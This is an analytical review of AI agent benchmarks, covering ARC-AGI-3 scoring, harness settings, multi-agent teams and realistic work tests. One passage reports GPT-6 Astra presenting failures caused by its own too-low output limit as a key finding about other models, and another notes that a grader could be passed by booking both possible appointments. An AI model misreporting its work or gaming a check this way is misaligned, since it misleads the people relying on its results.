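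ARC Prize has 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models, and 55 are fully private and used for a competition. According to the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, the private games are harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics.

ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, which contradicts the paper. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. That result fits the paper better, but it comes from only one model.

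To check that two games differed enough, the developers looked for a single program that solves both. If that program was less than about half as long as the two games' separate solutions combined, they considered the games too similar.

Every ARC-AGI-3 game was also tested with random play. A random player should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except on opening levels. For example, random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts. A separate check required that random play not beat any later level within a million steps.

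Finally, about ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt, no instructions and roughly 20 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. This rule is lenient, since a game that each person had only a 10% chance of completing would still pass 26% of the time with ten testers.

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical player can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts on the public games, and 145 of them (42%) completed every level. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

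### The score

Action efficiency is how few actions an agent needs, compared with people, to complete a task it has not seen before. ARC Prize calculates it for each level:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

An uncompleted level scores zero. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number. It cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, so an agent cannot make up for missing levels by being very fast on the others. The benchmark score is the average of all game scores.

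Suppose an agent clears three of five levels and uses twice as many actions as the human baseline on each. Its score on each of those levels is (1/2)², or 25%. The three levels have weights of 1, 2 and 3 out of a total of 15, so the game score is 0.25 × 6/15 = 10%. The table gives other results for a five-level game.

| Levels completed | Agent's actions compared with the human baseline | Game score |
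|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same | 6.7% |
| 3 | the same | 40% |
| 3 | twice as many | 10% |
| 5 | twice as many | 25% |
| 5 | five times as many | 4% |

ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level, so a model that completes a game scores at least about 4%. A model that averages 0.5% can have completed at most one game in eight. Scores as low as those in March therefore mean that the models finished almost nothing, and slow but successful play cannot explain them.

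The square is meant to penalise trial and error. The program that won a 2025 preview competition, with a score of 12.58%, learned to predict which actions would change the grid and then tried as many of those as it could. Scarfe, who interviewed the team, reports that the program's performance collapsed once the organisers added action efficiency to the scoring.

Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent can think for an hour or test a thousand plans in its own simulation without losing points, so the score reflects how much experience the agent needed, not how much computation it used.

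### Which human

At launch, the human baseline for each level was the second-best player's result. In April, ARC Prize replaced this with a median, because a lucky early choice by one player could set a baseline that nobody else could reach by reasoning. It also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, so that an otherwise excellent run could make up for one weak level.

The paper calls the new baseline the "upper-median" human, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, refers to the median action count among players who completed the level. These measures can differ only when an even number of players finish. If four players need 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions, the median is 35 and the upper median is 40. ARC Prize's documentation specifies third place out of four, so the September wording is probably a looser description of the same rule.

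Both versions also leave out everyone who failed, which matters more. Only three of 14 players completed the last level of g50t, so the median there is the second-best player of the 14. On hard levels, the "median human" therefore did much better than most players.

momom2, a commenter on a discussion forum, objected that "100% human-solvable" and "below 1% for AI" are different measures, and accused ARC Prize of choosing a metric that guarantees high human scores. The accusation about motive goes beyond the evidence, but the two figures are indeed not comparable. One counts games that at least two people completed, and the other measures efficiency averaged over all games. OpenAI later used the published logs to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the models' scale. That is a better reference point than 100%.

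A score of 100% is also slightly easier to reach than ARC Prize suggested in April, when it wrote that a model with that score would match the baseline on every level. For example, an agent that earns 115% on four levels and 81% on the last, where it needed 11% more actions than the baseline, has a weighted average of 103.7%, which is capped at 100%.

### March to May: 160 replays

At release, all four leading models scored below 1% on the semi-private games. The paper reports 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.2% for GPT-5.4 and 0.1% for Grok 4.20. Launch-day figures in The Decoder, which predate the change of baseline, put Gemini first and Opus third. These differences are too small to show which model was better.

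In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined how two newer models failed, using 160 replays and reasoning traces. The models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the scored runs, so its traces come from separate runs in which the researchers prompted it to explain itself.

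They describe three common failures. In the most frequent one, a model learned what an action did without seeing how it could help. In the game cd82, the player has to reproduce a target pattern by turning a container and dipping it in paint. Opus knew by step 4 that one key turned the container, and by step 6 it had seen what the paint key did. It never combined the two, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as the arcade game Breakout and wasted actions testing that idea. Prior knowledge can evidently harm an agent in a game designed to be unlike any other.

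In other cases a model completed a level for the wrong reason. The game ka59 shows how this happens:

1. Level 1 contains two characters and two target outlines. A click apparently lets the player switch to the second character.
2. Opus clicked and concluded that clicking teleports the character it already controls.
3. The level was forgiving enough for Opus to win anyway, in 37 actions. Its game score of 2.04% implies that the human baseline was about 28.
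4. Level 2 requires the player to match shapes and push them. Opus changed its theory to "click each target to fill it", which was also wrong, and never recovered.

Winning level 1 fitted both the true rule and the false one, like a "yes" to 8-10-12 in Wason's task. If clicking does switch characters, Opus could have clicked on an empty cell to see whether its character moved there. It had just won, so it had no obvious reason to try this. People also found this game hard. Three of ten completed all seven levels, and five got no further than level 1.

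The two models had almost equal scores but tended to fail in different ways. Opus settled on a theory early and acted on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. In ar25, a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but kept considering Tetris, Frogger and Pong. A prompt to consider more alternatives might therefore help an agent that fails like Opus but hurt one that fails like GPT-5.5.

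### July: two settings in the harness

Scores then rose. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and announced a new prompt that explicitly invites the model to write notes for later turns. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on 9 July. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

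OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at small puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness. The model reasons privately before each visible reply, but ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

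The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 grids. An agent that discovered a rule at step 20 would lose the evidence for it soon after step 60, and many levels take longer than that.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between actions. The other, compaction, replaces a long history with a summary, as in the Codex loop that Bolin describes. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

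These results cast some doubt on the May diagnosis. ARC Prize had concluded that GPT-5.5 could not turn its observations into a settled theory, but a model that loses its reasoning after each action would also reopen questions it had already answered. The replays show what the agent did, but not how much of it was due to the model and how much to the harness. It is less clear how far this applies to the Claude models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

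That headline's comparison is unsound, though, because OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public games and the 30.2% for Opus 5 comes from the semi-private ones.

### September: GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with both a standard harness and a provider adapter. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives the model everything needed to solve each game, but carries only the model's own notes from one turn to the next. The provider adapter uses the company's own tools for managing history, which for Astra retain private reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

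The table gives scores on the 55 semi-private games, with the cost of each run to the nearest $100. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
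| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Leading models seem either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency, because it thought a model able to finish a game would still need much more exploration.

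But they cost far more than people. The best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

In the standard harness, Astra wrote notes in a compact shorthand it had invented for the position of objects, the function of each control and the next few moves. In one game, a single line recorded which parts of a mechanism to extend or shorten, by how much and in what order. The notes had to be precise because anything Astra left out was gone on the next turn.

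In a third set-up, PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code. For tu93, a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. It wrote another program to compare its predictions with what it saw, which directly checked for a wrong hypothesis. Opus never made this kind of check in ka59. ARC Prize treats the results as those of a model with tools, since its human testers had neither a computer program nor a notepad.

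### Learning or memory

Astra's two scores reopened an argument about what the benchmark should measure. In its original paper, ARC Prize had refused to use any special harness for official scores, arguing that a future general intelligence would not need outside help with a new task. It also worried that a harness's designer could build an understanding of the games into it, and had some evidence for this. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one version of the public game tr87, but left it at 0% on another game, bp35. The Duke team had developed the harness on three other public games.

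OpenAI argues that no benchmark measures a model in isolation. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them that way, so a test that deletes this reasoning creates conditions that would rarely occur in actual use. The settings contain no information about the games, and any customer can turn them on.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this in his reply to the July results. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or with knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if they are available to all customers. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought the differences acceptable if everyone reports their settings and cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It still believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard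 harness.

Critics focused on how OpenAI used the higher score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. It notes that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had the adapter. With the standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement within two months.

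TNW also notes that Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort (96.7%) than with the standard harness and maximum effort (62.7%). With reasoning effort set to "none", the adapter should have little private reasoning to retain, so most of the gain over the standard harness's 35.2% probably comes from how the adapter handles the visible history.

The score with the standard harness was also higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort (35.2% against 17.5%). This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize did not test this explanation and ran each setting only once.

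In the July results, memory alone was not enough. GPT-5.6 Sol had both of OpenAI's settings and still reached only 38.3%, on games that may be easier than the semi-private ones. Astra scored higher even with the standard harness. The model and the memory arrangement both made a large difference, and an agent needs both to learn a game over many turns, because it has to work out the rules and then remember them.

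The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier and did not have to rely on written notes. The standard harness tests whether a model can decide what it will need later and write it down, which may also matter in practice. A low score there can mean either that the agent did not understand the game or that it left something important out of its notes.

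How an agent uses its memory can matter even more than how much it remembers. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness called Schema, in which a model writes the rules of a game as a program, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. They report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema. The same model had scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings.

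This fits the evidence from EpiCompass that agents do better when they have to check each hypothesis against all the data. But the score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. Anyone designing a harness also had access to the public games.

### October to December

By late November, several companies had models that scored close to the maximum. The table lists each model's best score from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not specify the harness. The ARC-AGI-2 column gives the same models' scores on ARC Prize's earlier static puzzles.

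| Model | Month of release or test | ARC-AGI-2 (static) | ARC-AGI-3 (interactive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, newer version | October | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.1% |
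| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |

Static scores predict interactive scores poorly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are almost level on the static puzzles but 70 points apart on the games, and GPT-5.6 did much better than Sonnet 5.5 on the puzzles but much worse on the games. Some of these differences may come from the harness, because switching to the adapter raised Astra's score by between 36 and 81 points, depending on the reasoning effort.

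ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both kinds of score for two of the leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, at 81.2%, so which company is in first place depends on the harness.

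Entrants in the ARC-AGI-3 competition had to publish their code and run their systems without internet access, which excluded commercial models. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, which was not enough for the $700,000 Grand Prize. Its entry at the halfway stage in June, described in ARC Prize (2026), was a small open model that played by writing and running Python programs.

### What deterministic games can settle

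In March, the technical paper attributed the low scores partly to limits in how models explore, revise hypotheses and plan under uncertainty. The autumn results show that the best agents have overcome these limits in games of this kind. They can now enter an unfamiliar game without instructions, work out its rules and goal, and finish it in fewer actions than most of the people who complete it. Better memory alone cannot explain this, since neither OpenAI's settings nor the standard harness supplies any facts about a game.

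Two other explanations remain possible to some degree. The semi-private games could have leaked, although ARC Prize requires the companies that receive them to agree not to retain the data. The competition uses the fully private games, which ARC Prize gives to only a few trusted partners, and the entries run offline. So the 72.56% result is fairly good evidence that a system can succeed without a leak, although Tufa Labs built its system for this benchmark.

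Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. A company could have generated many such games and trained its model on them, as may have happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, and outsiders cannot check what a commercial model was trained on.

The results also come from unusually orderly games. ARC Prize notes that the games' mechanics and goals are deterministic and closed-ended, and it does not regard Astra as a general intelligence. Because the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, one observation can conclusively refute a rule. In *BoxingGym*, by contrast, an agent has to decide whether a surprising result is evidence or noise. Many of the games also let the player undo a move, and people could restart a level, so a careless experiment wastes actions but does no lasting damage. Each level has a definite end, so the agent knows when it has succeeded even if, as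 in ka59, it has misunderstood why.

The single score combines how well an agent explores, models the game, finds the goal and carries out a plan. For people, the paper partly separates these skills by comparing the best first attempts with an estimate of the fewest actions needed by someone who already knows the game. ARC Prize could make a similar comparison for models by giving an agent the rules and the goal at the start of some private games. The difference in its score would show how much it loses by having to discover them.

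## Evidence from realistic work tasks

Ordinary work gives agents fewer signals of success than ARC-AGI-3, where an agent always learns when it has completed a level. A customer may forget to mention a requirement, and a report can contain an error that nobody points out. Tests on realistic work can show whether the demands isolated in experiments and games matter there too, but their results are harder to interpret because researchers can seldom hide one fact and keep everything else the same.

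### Dividing a task among agents

Teams of agents provide some indirect evidence. If three agents share Example A, each can run one test at the same time, and together they always identify the fault. If three agents share Example B and each opens one box at the same time, they succeed one time in 21, the same rate as the solver that fixes its look-ups in advance. They could take turns and pass on what they read on the slips, but then they would be doing one agent's work with extra messages. A team should therefore do no better than a single agent on a task with strong sequential dependence, and worse if the messages use up part of its budget.

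Kim and Liu define an agentic task by comparing acting with answering immediately. They tested a single agent against four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns parts of the task and combines the results. In a decentralised team, the members discuss the task with one another. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct discussion between members. The study covers 260 configurations, each with one model in one arrangement on one of six benchmarks. The nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

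All arrangements had the same tools and the same maximum total number of steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. The paper is less clear about tokens. It describes the total as equal in one passage, but in another it reports that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance.

| Benchmark | Work | Success of a single agent | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralised team |
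|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | junior financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding facts in documents | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench | jobs on a command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| WorkBench | common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| PlanCraft | crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

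The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the centralised team raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. On PlanCraft, even the best team, the hybrid, scored 39% lower than the single agent. The small differences on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench mean little, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks from those benchmarks.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. A single agent searched for news about a merger, then looked through company filings, and ran short of steps before it had done enough research. In a centralised team, one agent took the news, another the filings and a third the effects on operations. Members of an independent team could not share what they found, but the team still scored 57% higher than a single agent. Most of the gain from using a team therefore did not depend on agents changing what they looked for in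 response to each other's findings.

Kim and Liu attribute the losses on PlanCraft to its strict sequence of steps. PlanCraft also left little room for improvement, because a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, and the study found that teams tend not to help above that level. But WorkBench and SWE-bench Verified were also above it, and their worst losses were only 11% and 15%, so something else about PlanCraft must explain most of its losses.

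### How sequential PlanCraft is

Kim and Liu's three-turn example of efficient play illustrates sequential dependence poorly, because only the recipe is hidden. A model that remembered the recipe from public Minecraft guides could carry out the rest of the run as a fixed plan.

In the team's version of the task, one agent researched the recipe, a second checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting. Kim and Liu call the first two jobs redundant. The loss therefore seems to come more from organising three agents for a job that needs one than from a problem with passing on new findings. They similarly conclude that coordination does harm once it is more complex than the task.

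Steps can also have a fixed order without depending on feedback. In PlanCraft, the agent has to put the stone on the grid before it can craft the wall, but it doesn't need to learn anything from the first step to know the second. PlanCraft meets the criterion of partial observability only weakly, and in the printed run the agent has one chance to adapt, after the recipe appears. Single agents failed 43% of the tasks, so many tasks must be harder than the wall and may require more revision.

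The paper also gives each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, meant to reflect both sequential dependence and difficulty. PlanCraft scores 0.42 and Finance Agent 0.41, yet teams improved results on one and worsened them on the other. BrowseComp-Plus has by far the highest score, 0.84, and a decentralised team outperformed the single agent on it by 9%. Kim and Liu respond that the effect of a team depends on whether the task can be divided. This is plausible, but they reached this view by examining runs after they knew the results.

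They also fitted a formula that predicts which arrangement will do best. It was right for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a formula that uses only the model's capability. This does not test their explanation, because the formula contains no direct measure of sequential dependence and the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks. A direct test would give the same teams two versions of one task, one where the facts are available in any order and one where they are available only in sequence. Without that test, the PlanCraft result is good evidence that dividing some tasks is harmful, but weaker evidence about the reason.

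### Epoch AI's own work

Tasks taken from real jobs are not necessarily partially observable. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI. They found the tasks well defined and relatively self-contained, and concluded that even high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs.

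Epoch then tested models on work its own staff do regularly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

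Epoch's researchers graded the results by the standards they apply to staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general capability index.

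One failure from October closely matches the experiments on revising a hypothesis. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The missing answers could have come from either the models' lack of ability or the output limit, and Astra could have found out which by doing a few runs with a higher limit, but it didn't.

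Other failures had little to do with missing information. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one. The models generally did better on coding and data analysis than on work that requires judgement, such as learning a style from examples or designing an informative experiment. The score combines these abilities, so it does not measure how much of the shortfall comes from missing information.

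The test is also harsher than ordinary work, where an employee can ask a colleague a question or revise a draft after comments. The 65% covers only tasks the models had not yet mastered. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

These scores are much lower than scores in games. GPT-6 Astra came close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter. Mantell and Stewart report that it also won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty of *Slay the Spire*, a computer card game in which the player plans around cards not yet drawn. Skill at exploring a closed world with a clear goal has evidently not been enough to meet an employer's standard.

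### Problems that nobody mentions

A client may not know which facts matter, or even which question to ask. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) builds this problem into 50 simulated tax assignments with 1,789 files in total. In one case, a woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but did not mention that she would lose the break if the sale was delayed past the end of August 2027.

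The tax break usually requires the owner to have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale, so the deadline follows from the date she moved out. The agent already had that date, but it missed a question the client had not asked. More searching would not necessarily have helped. Surge AI sells data and evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such gaps exist, but anyone can check the reasoning here.

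In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rated tasks on 16 features of "messiness", including whether the agent has to seek out information, whether it can make irreversible mistakes, and whether the environment changes on its own. Models did worse on messier tasks than the length of those tasks would predict, but they improved over time at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones.

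The first result suggests that clean benchmarks overstate what agents can do at work, and the second suggests that messiness delays progress but doesn't stop it. Neither result shows the effect of information-seeking alone, because METR summed the features into one score. A task that requires searching may also penalize mistakes or lack a clear standard of success, and any of these could cause the agent to fail. Most of METR's tasks also had few of the features, so the trend for very messy work is less certain.

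### Customers who reveal their needs when asked

Customer service comes closer to a controlled test, because a program can play the customer and hold back facts according to set rules. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), published in October, contains 1,588 such tasks in 42 fields. A language model plays the customer, using a private handbook that contains the full request, the reasons for it and rules about what to disclose. The customer's first message states the immediate need but leaves out some details, which the agent gets only by asking.

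The agent must also find the right tools in a large catalogue, where several may do similar jobs and some descriptions are out of date. The catalogue has six versions, and tools may split, merge or disappear from one to the next, so a procedure that worked before may fail or become needlessly slow. The catalogue doesn't change during a task.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Share of the needed tools it retrieved |
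|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness | 42% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 42% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 77% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 27% | 70% |

Missing tools could account for many of the best agents' failures, even if those agents found most of the tools. If a task needs five tools and an agent finds each with a probability of 90%, it has all five only about 60% of the time, although it can sometimes complete the task by another route. The figures therefore do not show that the best agents failed because they did not ask the customer enough.

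Qiao and colleagues would need a control like the full brief in Tang and colleagues' planning study to measure the effect of the customer's silence. The control would include the whole handbook in the first message and use the same catalogue. Without it, the 42% figure measures asking, searching and acting together.

Seven of the nine agents tested scored between 27% and 33%, despite large differences in general ability. These agents may share an obstacle, such as the difficulty of the catalogue or the behaviour of the simulated customer, which DeepSeek-V3.2 played in every run. GPT-5.5 gained about 10 points when it ran in Codex, so the harness mattered more than the choice among most of these models.

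The grading rule may also reduce the need to ask the customer questions. τ-bench let an agent pass some tasks by doing nothing, whereas this benchmark checks that the agent made every required change to the database. It does not penalise extra changes, so an agent unsure which of two appointments a customer wanted could in principle book both and pass.

Agents also wasted some effort on tasks they completed. GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 64% efficiency on these tasks, where 100% means using no more tool calls than the shortest known route. Qiao and colleagues found that methods for learning reusable procedures helped at first but did not reliably keep up as the tools changed. This is a slower form of the problem in Wason's task, because the agent has no reason to look for a better procedure while the old one still works.

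### What interactive scores add to general capability

A benchmark designer could object that all these tests mostly measure how capable a model is. If models ranked the same on static questions and interactive tasks, the cheaper static test would be enough to choose between them.

Kim and Liu provide some support for this view. They measure the general capability of nine models with an index that combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, and the models score between 42 and 71. Average performance on the six interactive benchmarks rose with the index in all three companies' model families. In their fitted formula, capability had a positive and statistically significant effect, and they saw no sign that it levelled off.

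The same paper also contains evidence on the other side. Kim and Liu calculated each model's average score as a single agent on the six benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.45 with the general index. Differences in the index therefore account for about a fifth of the differences in interactive scores (r² = 0.20). When they replaced the index with the interactive average, their formula explained 41% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to, up from 37%.

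Both numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. With nine models, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.86, so there could be no relationship or a very strong one. Random error in the interactive scores also lowers the correlation, and two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks. The improvement from 37% to 41% is small compared with the variation in the result between data splits. It is also partly circular, because the interactive average comes from the same benchmarks whose results the formula predicts.

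The ARC scores listed earlier for eight models support the same conclusion and have the same weakness. The correlation between their static and interactive scores is 0.66, with an interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.9. The three models with the best static scores also have the three best interactive scores, in the same order, but the relationship does not hold among the other five. Newer models tend to be better at both kinds of task, which raises the correlation even if the two abilities are distinct. Differences between harnesses probably lower it.

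Comparisons within a single index avoid some of these problems. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* divides Epoch's general index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The overall score would therefore mislead someone choosing a coding agent. Agents usually do software benchmarks by acting and reading the results, whereas mathematics problems mostly state everything the solver needs. But the subjects differ in many other ways, and the three-point gap in software engineering may reflect knowledge of programming more than skill in using feedback.

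The two models then tied for the lead on Epoch's work tasks, so the general index was a reasonable guide to which models would do well, but a poor guide to whether their work would meet the employee standard, which the top models in November still missed. ARC-AGI-3 is now similarly limited as a guide to the leading models, because their scores of 97% to 100% vary too little to correlate much with other results.

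The strongest evidence that interactive scores add information beyond general scores still comes from experiments such as *GSM-Agent*, which tested models both with the necessary facts supplied and with the same facts withheld, and found large differences between models only when they had to search. To find out whether such differences carry over to realistic work tasks, researchers would have to measure how much scores drop in many models when the facts are withheld, then check whether the drop predicts failures on tasks like Epoch's among models with equal general scores.
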